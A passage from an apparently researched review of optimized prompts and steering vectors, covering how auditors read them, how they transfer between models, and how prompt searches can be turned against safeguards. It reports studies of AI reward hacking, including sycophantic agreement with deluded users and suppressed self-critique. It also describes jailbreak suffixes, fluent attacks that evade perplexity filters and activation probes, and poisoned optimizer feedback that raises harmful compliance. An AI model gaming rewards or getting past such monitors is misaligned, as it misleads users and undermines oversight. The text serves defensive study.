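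Some of the readable questions were also poor. For the target answer "the Triple Entente; Allied Powers", BayesPrompt produced "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and the model answered "France". The experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters, and each prompt had one short target answer. Nobody has tried the method with a persona direction as the target.

### Prompts written by a language model

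Optimizers such as ProTeGi and GEPA avoid most of this problem by having a language model write every candidate. GEPA uses two models. An executor carries out the tasks, and an optimizer revises the executor's system prompt:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from a pool, and the executor uses it on a batch of training tasks.
2. The optimizer reads the prompt, the tasks, the answers and their rewards, then writes a new version.
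3. The executor tries the new version on the same batch. If the average reward rises, GEPA tests the prompt on separate validation tasks and adds it to the pool.

GEPA selects the next prompt to revise only from those with the best score on at least one validation task. This keeps prompts that contain a useful trick for a few tasks, even if their average score is poor. At the end of the run, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score.

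Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used GEPA to study reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. They built three environments with known flaws:

- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earns the reward by following it.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, users ask about delusional ideas. The model earns a reward for agreeing, but only if notes from earlier conversations show that the user trusts AI uncritically.
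- In Word Chain, the model links two words through common phrases and must then list possible flaws in its answer. A language model grades the whole reply, so admitting flaws can lower the reward.

The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and three commercial models were used in turn as the optimizer. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which changes its weights to increase the reward. They checked whether the optimized prompts or the trained model's written reasoning stated the hack.

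The hack was spelled out more consistently in the prompts of models that hacked often. One Targeted Sycophancy prompt tells the executor to work out whether the user "trusts AI blindly" and, if so, never to debunk the user's belief. With this prompt, the model hacked on 92% of the questions where it could. An operator could see the problem by reading the prompt, without special tools.

However, in most of the runs, Biddulph and Carroll had told the optimizer to look for hacks. This made a large difference in Word Chain, where, at similar hacking rates, prompts from those runs stated the hack in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for prompts from ordinary GEPA and 1% for the trained model's reasoning. The 32% comes from a single run, because ordinary GEPA rarely found the hack there. In Targeted Sycophancy, the reasoning of the models that hacked most stated the hack 45% of the time, but this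 might have been about 75% with a different judge.

Finding a hack in a prompt was also a fairly good sign that the model would carry it out. Depending on the environment, 78% to 87% of the prompts that stated a hack caused it at least 40% of the time. Hinted MMLU had more false alarms. Of its 56 prompts with hacking rates of 20% or less, 30 still stated the hack, mostly because the executor didn't reliably follow the instruction.

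Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that a model can carry out without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitoring that writing less effective than reading the prompt. They expect prompts to have a smaller advantage with more complicated hacks. A prompt can also leave out bad behaviour that the executor already shows without it. In an early version of Word Chain, the executor rarely criticised its own answers under any system prompt, so GEPA didn't have to include that hack in the prompt.

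### Deleting and shortening instructions

A readable prompt can be easier to repair as well as to check. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the parts of each prompt that caused hacking. In all three environments, hacking fell and the models did better on the intended task. They also tried this without describing the hack, asking the model only to remove anything that exploited a flaw in the scoring. That worked about as well in two environments but not in Word Chain:

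| Word Chain prompt | Score on the intended task | Hacking rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.39 | 47 |
| After deletion, with the hack described | 0.49 | 25 |
| After deletion, with a general description | 0.41 | 43 |

When the model had only the general description, it left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". These look harmless unless the reader knows that every user asks for a critique. So an auditor needs to see the task as well as the prompt.

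Optimized prompts can be long and contain instructions that do nothing. To find these, Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro divide a prompt into pieces and repeatedly suggest which ones to remove, based on the results of earlier attempts. The table gives the shortest versions that kept at least 90% of the original reward:

| Prompt | Characters before | Characters after | Reward before | Reward after |
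|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Chain | 1,787 | 663 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 3,537 | 1,927 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Hinted MMLU, hint in fake grading code | 742 | 208 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

All three shortened versions still state the hack. The last one omits the instruction to answer ordinary questions correctly, presumably because the model does so anyway. Shortening keeps the instructions that change the reward but can drop those the model would follow by default.

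This kind of editing can still miss prompts that cause hacking indirectly, without a clear instruction to hack. Biddulph and Carroll found such prompts in rare cases.

### Clear instructions that work for another reason

Reading a prompt can also mislead people about why it works. Melcer and colleagues studied an optimized prompt that did especially well on logic puzzles about who is lying. It had eight sections of advice, mostly about being systematic and thorough. They tested the prompt with each section removed in turn, then tested each section alone. The third section had a clear effect on accuracy.

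That section told the model never to accept "unknown" as an answer too early, because the puzzles "ALWAYS" have definite answers. This is false, since some of the puzzles can't be fully solved. But "unknown" was rarely correct, and the model chose it too often. Discouraging that answer improved overall accuracy but lowered it on the puzzles where "unknown" was correct.

The false claim came from an ordinary mistake, not from tampering with the feedback. A language model acting as critic gave definite answers to a puzzle that had none, and the optimizer turned this into a general rule. Optimizers that saw the correct answers usually wrote more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before choosing "unknown". The model often followed this advice only partly and did worse.

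An auditor who read the successful prompt would probably conclude that it made the model reason more carefully. An auditor who noticed the false claim might delete it as an error and be surprised when accuracy fell. The section-by-section test showed which part mattered, but the reason became clear only from the distribution of answers.

### Predicting behaviour from a prompt

An auditor can test whether a prompt is understandable by trying to predict its effects. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a language model as the auditor in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Their prompts came from training data with hidden effects. For example, a model with a system prompt to love cats can write lists of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers may come to prefer cats too.

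Their method, SALVE, searches for a system prompt that explains such data. It first optimizes a soft prompt to make the data as probable as possible. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the soft prompt's vectors into sentences. SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best fit the data. It worked much better than Akar's attempt to replace each vector with the nearest token.

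Hu and colleagues ran each method 20 times on number lists from models that loved one of four animals:

| Prompt | Loss on the data | Prompt names the animal | Model states the preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | – | 4 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88 |
| Original system prompt | 0.410 | – | 98 |

GCG's strings achieved nearly half of the original prompt's reduction in loss, but they hardly changed which animal the model preferred. An unreadable prompt can therefore do fairly well on the search objective without producing the intended trait.

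The auditor test used data selected to make models sycophantic or misaligned. The auditor read a recovered prompt and predicted five ways the model's behaviour might have changed. Another language model then checked whether any prediction matched the intended trait. This was repeated ten times for each prompt.

For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt that usually led the auditor to the right trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen data scored close to zero. However, the auditor had five guesses each time, and the result counts only the best of three runs. The auditor also only had to identify one strong trait, which is easier than predicting every side effect.

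The recovered prompts also contained some invented details. One contained both a promise only to compliment the user and a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". An auditor who took every sentence seriously would have predicted behaviour unrelated to the data.

SALVE also recovered descriptions of the trait when the original model got it from activation steering instead of a system prompt, so it might be able to describe a vector's effect in words. Nobody has given an auditor RESGA's prompts, and it is hard to see how an auditor could infer reduced sycophancy from "Confederate Telegraph".

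### Auditing one prompt

These experiments suggest how to audit a prompt such as "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions". An auditor should first write down what the prompt would do if it worked through its meaning. In this case, the model should contradict users more often when they are wrong, but not when they are right. Recording this prediction before seeing the results makes it harder to invent an explanation that fits them.

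The next step is to remove parts of the prompt. An eight-token prompt has only 254 shorter versions that keep the original order, so an auditor can test them all. With 200 questions each, that takes about 51,000 short tests, less work than the search that found the prompt. Some versions will look better or worse by chance, so the auditor should repeat the important comparisons on new questions. It also helps to replace tokens with several alternatives, because a single odd replacement can be disruptive in itself. The last token deserves particular attention because RESGA measures its score there.

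Paraphrasing a prompt tests whether its meaning causes the effect. The meaning is probably the cause if ten different ways of asking the model to correct misconceptions all reduce sycophancy by a similar amount, but probably not if only the exact string works. The seed for this prompt already failed as a paraphrase, with an error rate of 71.2% compared with 51.7% for the optimized prompt. Swapping the answer letters in the same test would also check for token priming.

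The auditor should then look for changes in behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention, such as factual accuracy, answers to political questions and refusals of harmful requests. Comparing the results with those for a random eight-token string would separate the side effects of this prompt from those of adding any strange text.

An auditor with access to the model's activations can also check which SAE features the prompt changes, although the features' labels can be wrong. Saini and colleagues found that SAEGA's prompts consistently weakened features associated with sycophancy and mostly left others unchanged. RESGA's prompts and the steering vector had noisier effects and often activated unrelated features. This is some evidence that SAEGA is interpretable, but it isn't an independent check because SAEGA chooses its prompts partly for their effect on such features.

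A steering vector allows similar tests, with some differences:

| Check | Optimized prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Reading it | Possible, but the text may be meaningless | Only through feature labels or the examples used to build it |
| Removing parts | Delete or replace tokens | Remove individual features |
| Testing the meaning | Paraphrase the text | Rebuild the vector from different examples |
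| Varying the strength | No direct way | Change α or reverse its sign |
| Testing behaviour | Text access is enough | Requires control of the running model |

An auditor can also test a steering vector by varying its strength, α, and checking whether the trait grows and shrinks with it, as it should. This test isn't available for a prompt, whose effect on the activations varies from one question to another.

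An unreadable prompt is therefore not much easier to audit than a vector, except that outsiders can test it without special access. If an auditor finds a harmful instruction in a readable prompt, the operator can delete that sentence and rerun the tests without starting a new search.

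## The same search turned against safeguards

A prompt search optimizes a score, and the algorithm works the same way whatever behavior the score measures. If someone replaces RESGA's examples of sycophantic and frank answers with examples of complying with and refusing harmful requests, the same code will search for text that weakens refusals.

Saini and colleagues warn in their impact statement that someone could adapt their pipeline to target safety-related SAE features and so automate the discovery of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They ask for "appropriate access controls" on any deployment. An operator can also weaken refusals by accident, as Li and colleagues showed with their unsafe personas.

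### Suppressing refusals was harder than getting German

Akar's suffixes for suppressing refusals did much worse than the German ones. A classifier judged 27% of the replies harmful on Gemma-2-2B and 41% on Qwen3-1.7B. The steering vector that the suffixes imitated reached only 50% on Gemma, which explains some of the suffixes' weakness there. Suffixes trained on many prompts mostly transferred poorly, working on 10% of prompts or fewer in seven of ten tests on another model.

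Akar also measured success by counting replies that avoided a list of common refusal phrases. The success rate under this check was generally about twice the classifier's, and on Gemma it was 91% instead of 27%. A reply can avoid every phrase on the list and still contain nothing harmful, so a published success rate means little without a description of how the replies were judged. Akar also applied the classifier to another paper's outputs and found a substantially lower success rate than the paper had reported.

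Automated graders can also undercount successful attacks. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), one of the two researchers read 618 replies, most of them hard to judge, and counted 494 successful attacks. The automated graders counted 402.

### Filters that look for improbable text

A perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability. The operator measures the cross-entropy of ordinary prompts and sets a threshold above most of those values. This works well against strings from plain GCG, because its objective doesn't reward probable text.

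Averaging cross-entropy over the whole prompt can hide a short string of gibberish, so some filters score the text in short windows and use the highest result. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a 60-token question has a mean cross-entropy of 3. Adding 20 tokens of gibberish with a mean of 9 raises the average to only 4.5, which passes, but a window over the gibberish scores 9. A fluency penalty lowers the same cross-entropy that the filter measures, and if it brings the added text down to 4.5, the prompt passes both tests.

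Alotaibi and Ahmed put a windowed filter and six other safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. They set the filter to block 1% of a set of ordinary instructions. It blocked all 100 harmful requests that carried an optimized suffix, but none of the 100 that a different search had built from readable sentences. The filter would probably block some, but not all, prompts from a search with a fluency penalty.

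*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) tested suffixes from five attack methods, several of which aim for fluent text. It compared 1,012 attack prompts with 1,012 harmless ones chosen to have similar perplexities. Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so guessing would score 0.5.

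| Detector | Range over six models |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 0.46–0.51 |
| Windowed perplexity, best window size | 0.77–0.91 |
| Running total of entropy | 0.82–0.91 |

The first result follows from the way they chose the harmless prompts. The third detector is their own. It uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and keeps a running total W:

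W ← max(0, W + Z)

Z is the entropy at the current token minus the median entropy over the system prompt, divided by a measure of the usual spread. In ordinary text, Z is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the running total W keeps falling back towards zero. In an optimized suffix, Z tends to stay positive. Values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 are unremarkable individually but add up to 3. Keeping a running total seems to matter more than using entropy, because a running total of ordinary surprise did even better on Llama-2-7B.

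False alarms are a bigger problem than these scores suggest. On Llama-2-7B, 20% of the prompts that set off the entropy detector were harmless, in a test where half the prompts were attacks. These figures and the detector's accuracy score imply that it caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. If 4% of a service's prompts were attacks, the detector would raise about 34 correct alarms and 210 false ones per 1,000 prompts. Ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms, since the test's harmless prompts were unusually hard to tell from attacks.

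The detector is therefore more useful for deciding which prompts need a slower check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, by sending only suspicious prompts to Llama Guard. This cut the number of calls by 42% without lowering overall accuracy. They didn't test attacks designed to keep entropy steady, though they note that attackers may try this.

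A filter could also block honest uses of optimized prompts. For example, a hosting company's filter might reject RESGA's mixed English, Chinese and Korean prompt as an attack, even though it was meant to reduce sycophancy.

### Monitoring activations

An operator can also look for signs of an attack in the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and raises an alarm when the sum is high. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks produced recognisable patterns in the activations of eight models. Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers first used probes to study what a model represents and later adapted them to detect misuse.

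The best evidence from real use comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads every layer while Claude writes and averages its score over recent tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't raise an alarm. When the score is high, a separate classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

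In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so at most one in 2,000 was flagged by mistake. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past the system and found one serious vulnerability. None found a method that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

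Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes did much worse. The table shows how often four of their safeguards blocked harmful requests to Vicuna, and how often harmless requests went unanswered. The last column includes the 8% of harmless requests that Vicuna refused without any safeguard.

| Safeguard | Plain harmful requests (%) | With optimized suffix (%) | Fluent attacks (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
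|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity filter | 0 | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| Probe, middle layer | 89 | 22 | 0 | 26 |
| Probe, early layer | 21 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Guard model | 98 | 98 | 96 | 26 |

The middle-layer probe detected most plain harmful requests but none of the fluent attacks. The search that produced these attacks could check every candidate against the probe and keep those that passed, whereas Anthropic's testers could only submit queries. Anthropic's probe also read all layers, and Cunningham and colleagues found that using fewer layers made it less accurate. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that a probe is much weaker once an attacker can freely test prompts against it.

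False alarm rates also depend on the kind of requests the probe receives. When Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe to block about 1% of general instructions, it blocked 26% of harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

The guard model, a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, was by far the most effective safeguard. It cut the success rate of the fluent attacks from 74% to 3%. But an attack that used another language model to rewrite the requests got 19% of them through, even though it tried far fewer candidates.

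Combining all seven safeguards reduced the fluent attacks' success to 2%, hardly better than the guard model alone, and the system refused 83% of the harmless requests. When the safeguards ran separately, only 60% of the harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The safeguards therefore interact, and an operator has to test the whole combination on harmless traffic.

### Limits on gradient access

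RESGA and ActGCG both need gradients, so a company can prevent them from searching a closed model directly by returning only text. However, the fluent attacks and the rewritten requests in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests came from searches that didn't use gradients and instead ranked candidates by the probabilities the model gave to particular replies. A company that wants to make such searches harder should also consider withholding token probabilities and detector scores, which its own filters can still use.

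These limits don't protect models that anyone can download, but someone who controls an open model can edit its activations directly and has little need for an optimized prompt. The added risk is that a prompt found on an open model might work on a closed one. A successful steering attack doesn't show that this risk exists, because Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered state almost never has a matching prompt.

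### Poisoned feedback

An honest operator can end up with a harmful prompt if someone tampers with the optimizer. For example, a company might automatically improve its system prompt using customers' conversations that, for privacy reasons, no one at the company reads. Customers could then plant misleading text in their messages, and the resulting prompt would affect everyone who used the service.

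Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* with TextGrad, an optimizer that has a language model revise the prompt, as ProTeGi does. GPT-4.1 both answered the requests and revised the system prompt, over 50 rounds. In most runs, another model scored the answers for helpfulness. After each round, the researchers measured how often GPT-4.1 complied with harmful requests not used during optimization. The rate began at 7% or 8% in every run below, and the table shows how far the highest later rate was above or below it.

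| Material given to the optimizer | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, genuine helpfulness scores | −2 |
| Harmful requests, genuine correctness scores | +18 |
| Harmful requests, scores that secretly rewarded harm | +48 |
| Harmful requests containing fake feedback | +23 |
| The same, with correctness scores | +48 |
| Fake feedback, with 90% of requests from a mostly harmless set | +10 |
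| Harmful requests containing fake feedback, with the defence | +7 |

Harmful requests alone did no damage when the score measured helpfulness, because the optimizer added safety instructions in response. When the score measured correctness instead, the chatbot became less safe even though nobody had tampered with the scores. An operator can therefore make a chatbot less safe just by choosing a measure that ignores safety.

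The fake feedback was text inside the requests that looked like a high score for harmful ones. Planting it requires no access to the real scoring system. The proposed defence marks where each user's request begins and ends, so the optimizer can distinguish planted text from genuine feedback. The defence cut the increase from 23 points to 7 without reducing the helpfulness scores. It is easy enough to add to be worth using, but the chatbot still complied with harmful requests about twice as often as at the start.

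When Zhao and colleagues published the study at a conference in 2026, they added a test with GPT-5.1, a stronger model. Its initial rate was lower, at about 1%, but scores that rewarded harm raised it by 24 points.

Each result comes from one run, and reporting the highest rate from 50 rounds makes a chance increase more likely. The test with mostly harmless requests also has no matching run without fake feedback, so it isn't clear how much of the 10-point rise the feedback caused.

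Reading the final prompt would have revealed some of these attacks. One poisoned prompt, for example, openly told the chatbot to minimise refusals. A gradient search might hide an attack better. If someone mislabelled the examples used to build a persona direction, the search could produce an unreadable string with an unwanted effect that only tests of the model's behaviour would reveal. Nobody seems to have tried this attack.

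### Publishing prompts and restricting tools

Publishing an optimized prompt lets outsiders audit it. If the prompt bypasses a model's safeguards, companies can add it to their tests or block the exact string. But publication also helps people who couldn't have found the attack themselves, and a company can't withdraw it once it has spread.

Akar argues that the refusal suffixes are of little use to attackers because they succeed at modest rates and transfer poorly. Akar leaves harmful outputs out of the thesis and presents the work as a step towards defences against inputs that imitate malicious vectors. These suffixes do mostly transfer poorly, but the ones found on Qwen3-1.7B still worked on 32% and 40% of prompts with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Poor transfer on a few small models is also weak evidence about what a better search would find.

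Users can redirect the search tools by supplying different examples, which makes the tools more general than any single prompt. Saini and colleagues ask for access controls, but they and Akar have released their scripts publicly. Restricting this code now would probably achieve little, because GCG and EPO were already public. Controls make more sense for the details of a working safeguard, such as a probe's weights, because attackers who can query a probe can search for text that evades it.

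The case for publishing prompts that reduce traits such as sycophancy is strong, especially if researchers also report how the prompts affect refusals. If a prompt suppresses refusals in a model people currently use, researchers can publish its success rate and how they judged success, and send the exact text privately to the company that runs the model.

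## Whether an optimized prompt survives a change of model

Optimizers such as GEPA can work on a closed model directly, but a gradient search has to run on an open model, and its prompts then have to transfer to the closed one. Even a prompt that works may stop working when the provider replaces the model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that Verint, which sells software for customer-service centres, faces a replacement about every 12 months. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI gave customers a year to leave GPT-4-32k but only three months to leave GPT-4.5-preview.

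A hosted model can also change without getting a new name. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted sentences from prompts one at a time and measured how much each deletion changed a model's answer. Five repeat runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the same results, but their correlation with results from about two months earlier was 0.925, probably because Google had changed something in the meantime.

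How much changes for an optimized prompt depends on the new model. A new version often shares much of its training with the old one. A larger model from the same family usually has the same vocabulary but different weights. A model from another family may split the same text into different tokens, so an 8-token string found on Llama might become 12 tokens on Qwen, with a different last token. That difference could matter a lot because RESGA measures its score at the last token.

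The deletion experiment gives a rough idea of these differences. Related models responded more alike, but they still differed. Chlenski and colleagues measured the similarity with r², the share of the variation in one model's responses that another model's responses explain. The median r² over all 55 pairs of models was 0.45, compared with 0.83 for two versions of Llama 70B and 0.56 for the 7B and 14B Qwen models.

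### Unreadable strings on other models

In 2022, researchers used reinforcement learning to find prompts of two to five tokens for tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. The resulting prompts were gibberish, and many of them also worked on other models, even models of a different type. Prompts found on small models often did as well or better on larger ones, though moving a prompt from a large model to a smaller one could make it do much worse. But the largest of these models had 1.5 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow instructions as modern chatbots are.

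Later results are mixed. Melamed and colleagues found that their evil twins could transfer between models, but Akar's German suffix for Gemma-2-2B mostly failed on Gemma-2-9B unless a language model had rewritten it as readable text during the search. Prompts that work through their meaning therefore seem more likely to survive a change of model. Saini and colleagues searched for prompts separately on each of their three models, so their scores don't show whether "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," would reduce sycophancy in any model other than Llama.

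### Readable prompts on other models

Most of the evidence on transfer concerns readable prompts from optimizers such as GEPA, and it measures task accuracy rather than persona. Chlenski and colleagues ran GEPA separately for 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The task was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested each model on 400 questions with the prompts optimized for the other ten.

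When a model used a prompt optimized for a different model, its accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points compared with the original, unoptimized prompt. The effect depended on the direction, so a prompt could help when moved from one model to another but not the other way round. Models gave the same answer with a borrowed prompt as with the original one 90.4% of the time. That leaves about 38 changed answers per test, so a difference of two or three points for a single pair of models could easily be chance.

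The researchers also gave all 11 models the same ten new system prompts and recorded how each prompt shifted their answers. On average, one model's shifts explained only 9% of the variation in another's. The result was almost the same for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two models from the same company whose answers otherwise agreed closely. The figures for hosted models are uncertain because their interfaces often omitted the probability of one of the answers, and the researchers had to substitute a low value. Still, similar answers under one prompt are weak evidence that two models will respond similarly to a new one.

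Chlenski and colleagues also suggest that a borrowed prompt can pull a model's answers towards those of the model it came from. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the change in scores under a borrowed prompt correlated with the gap between the two models' original scores, at 0.71 on average. However, both the change and the gap are calculated by subtracting Qwen's original score, which tends to produce a positive correlation whatever the prompt does. Testing a prompt unrelated to the other model would show how much of the correlation comes from this subtraction.

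A test with chess puzzles was more encouraging. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) applied six optimizers to eight models. They then took the best prompt from each of seven models and ran it unchanged on the other seven. They took no prompt from the eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, because its best prompt was the original. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 prompt-model pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

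A large gain on the original model did not predict how well a prompt would transfer. The prompt optimized for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its original model, but it made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt optimized for Jev 1.13, a weaker model that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, improved all seven other models. The smallest of these improvements was 0.18 percentage points, or one puzzle out of 559. The largest raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% that the best optimizer averaged when it ran directly on DeepSeek.

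The chess results may be slightly too favourable. Lesort and colleagues chose the prompts by their scores on the same 559 puzzles they used to test transfer, so some prompts may suit those particular puzzles. The original prompt was also a single sentence asking for the best move, so adding general chess advice could help a lot.

### How local is "local" logic?

Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from a variant of GEPA. They optimized prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 for algebra proofs and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, then tried the prompts on three other models. They conclude that the gains often come from "local" logic, meaning reasoning advice that suits one model and fails to generalize. These are the percentages of correct answers with GEPA's starting prompt, its final prompt and a detailed handwritten prompt:

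| Model | Algebra: start | Algebra: final | Algebra: handwritten | GPQA: start | GPQA: final | GPQA: handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 88.9 | 94.4 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 61.1 | 47.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| GLM 5 | 91.7 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |

The table doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Every score is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that each test had only 36 questions, each worth 2.8 points. On the three other models, the final prompt beat the starting prompt in four of six comparisons and tied in the other two. The biggest improvement is on GPT-5.4-mini, not on DeepSeek, although DeepSeek couldn't score above 100%. The handwritten prompt beat the final prompt in three of the six comparisons, but by one question each time.

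*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports a similar pattern for prompts optimized on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks. The prompts usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they made results worse. Together, the studies suggest that a readable prompt keeps part of its benefit on some models and none on others, and that the only way to know how it will do on a new model is to test it there.

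A persona prompt might transfer better than a prompt that gives advice about chess or proofs, because any chat model can understand a request to correct misconceptions, whereas the advice may address mistakes that only some models make. But it might transfer worse because models differ in how sycophantic they are to begin with, so a prompt that makes one model suitably frank could make another needlessly argumentative.

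### Moving to a newer version

In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied a typical upgrade, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. They first took prompts optimized on GPT-3.5-turbo for five reasoning tasks and used them unchanged on GPT-4o. They then ran 15 rounds of an ordinary optimizer on GPT-4o, starting from either the default prompt or the old optimized one. The last column shows their own method, which also started from the old optimized prompt.

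| Accuracy on GPT-4o (%) | Default prompt | Old optimized prompt | Re-optimized from default | Re-optimized from old | Their method, from old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgement | 71.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 54.8 | 58.2 | 79.0 | 75.1 | 84.5 |
| Questions about a table | 92.9 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| Sentence similarity | 69.9 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
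| Entailment | 79.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 87.5 |

The old prompts helped on all five tasks, by 1.0 to 3.4 points. Ordinary re-optimization then made three of them worse, and on four tasks it worked better when it started from the default prompt. Davari and colleagues attribute this to such optimizers learning only from mistakes. When the language model that edits the prompt corrects an error, it can delete an instruction that was helping with other questions.

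The method adds a second kind of feedback. A language model reads some of the correct answers and identifies which parts of the prompt to keep, and the editor has to preserve those parts while fixing the mistakes. The method also collects each kind of feedback twice and merges the responses, so that one bad suggestion has less influence. It gave the best result on every task. However, the comparison includes no run of this method from the default prompt, so the old prompt may have contributed little to the final scores.

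Tripathi and colleagues report how model upgrades affected the prompts at their company, Tursio, which makes a search tool that turns questions into database queries. The prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than its predecessor. When a user asked about a change "over time", for instance, GPT-4.1 sorted the results by date only if the prompt told it to.

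After the engineers rewrote the prompts with more explicit rules and examples, GPT-4.1 passed every test. This result probably overstates how well the repair worked, because the engineers revised the prompts in response to test failures. The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues say their later procedure reduced this to a couple of weeks.

The old prompt needed much less work at Verint, where Casey and colleagues had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions from supplied documents in about 5.3 million chats a month. Qwen3-32B could use the prompt written for Haiku with only some added examples of the output format. It gave more correct answers than Haiku, by an estimated 9.8 points on the company's own questions and 6.4 points on a public set. Two OpenAI models couldn't follow the format consistently, so the company rejected them.

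Casey and colleagues then tried to improve the prompt for another candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. They rewrote it by hand, used Amazon's prompt-optimization tool and ran MIPROv2, an optimizer that searches over instructions and examples. None of these gave a clear improvement on both test sets. The MIPROv2 prompts raised accuracy by 7 or 8 points on the company's questions, but not on the public ones, and they led to more "I don't know" answers. With only 51 questions in the company's set, a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

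These companies used ordinary instructions, which people can fix by reading the failures and adding a rule, but nobody could fix an unreadable RESGA prompt this way.

### Steering vectors after a model changes

A steering vector is tied more closely to one model than a prompt is. The old vector can't be added to the new model's residual stream if that stream has a different number of dimensions. Even when the sizes match, two separately trained models may represent the same trait along different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that in experiments on very small models, a vector moved between separately trained copies could have the opposite of its intended effect.

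The proposed remedy is to run some texts through both models, find the rotation R that best lines up their activations, and rotate the vector before using it:

v(new) = R · v(old)

In a two-dimensional example, if the new model's activations are the old ones rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, the sycophancy vector (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a similar method for moving a vector from a small model to a larger one in the same family, where the map also has to change the number of dimensions. But rebuilding the vector is usually simpler, because anyone who can use a vector on the new model can also build one there, and a persona vector takes only a few hundred answers.

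Reuse works much better when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied vectors for backtracking, in which a model stops to reconsider its reasoning. A vector taken from a base model made the reasoning-trained version backtrack about as well as that version's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack, so fine-tuning had changed how the model used a direction it already had.

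A steering vector can still lose some of its effect when it is moved to another model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between related versions of the same model, such as the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Most swaps helped, but several gave only 28% to 74% of the improvement that the model got from its own vector.

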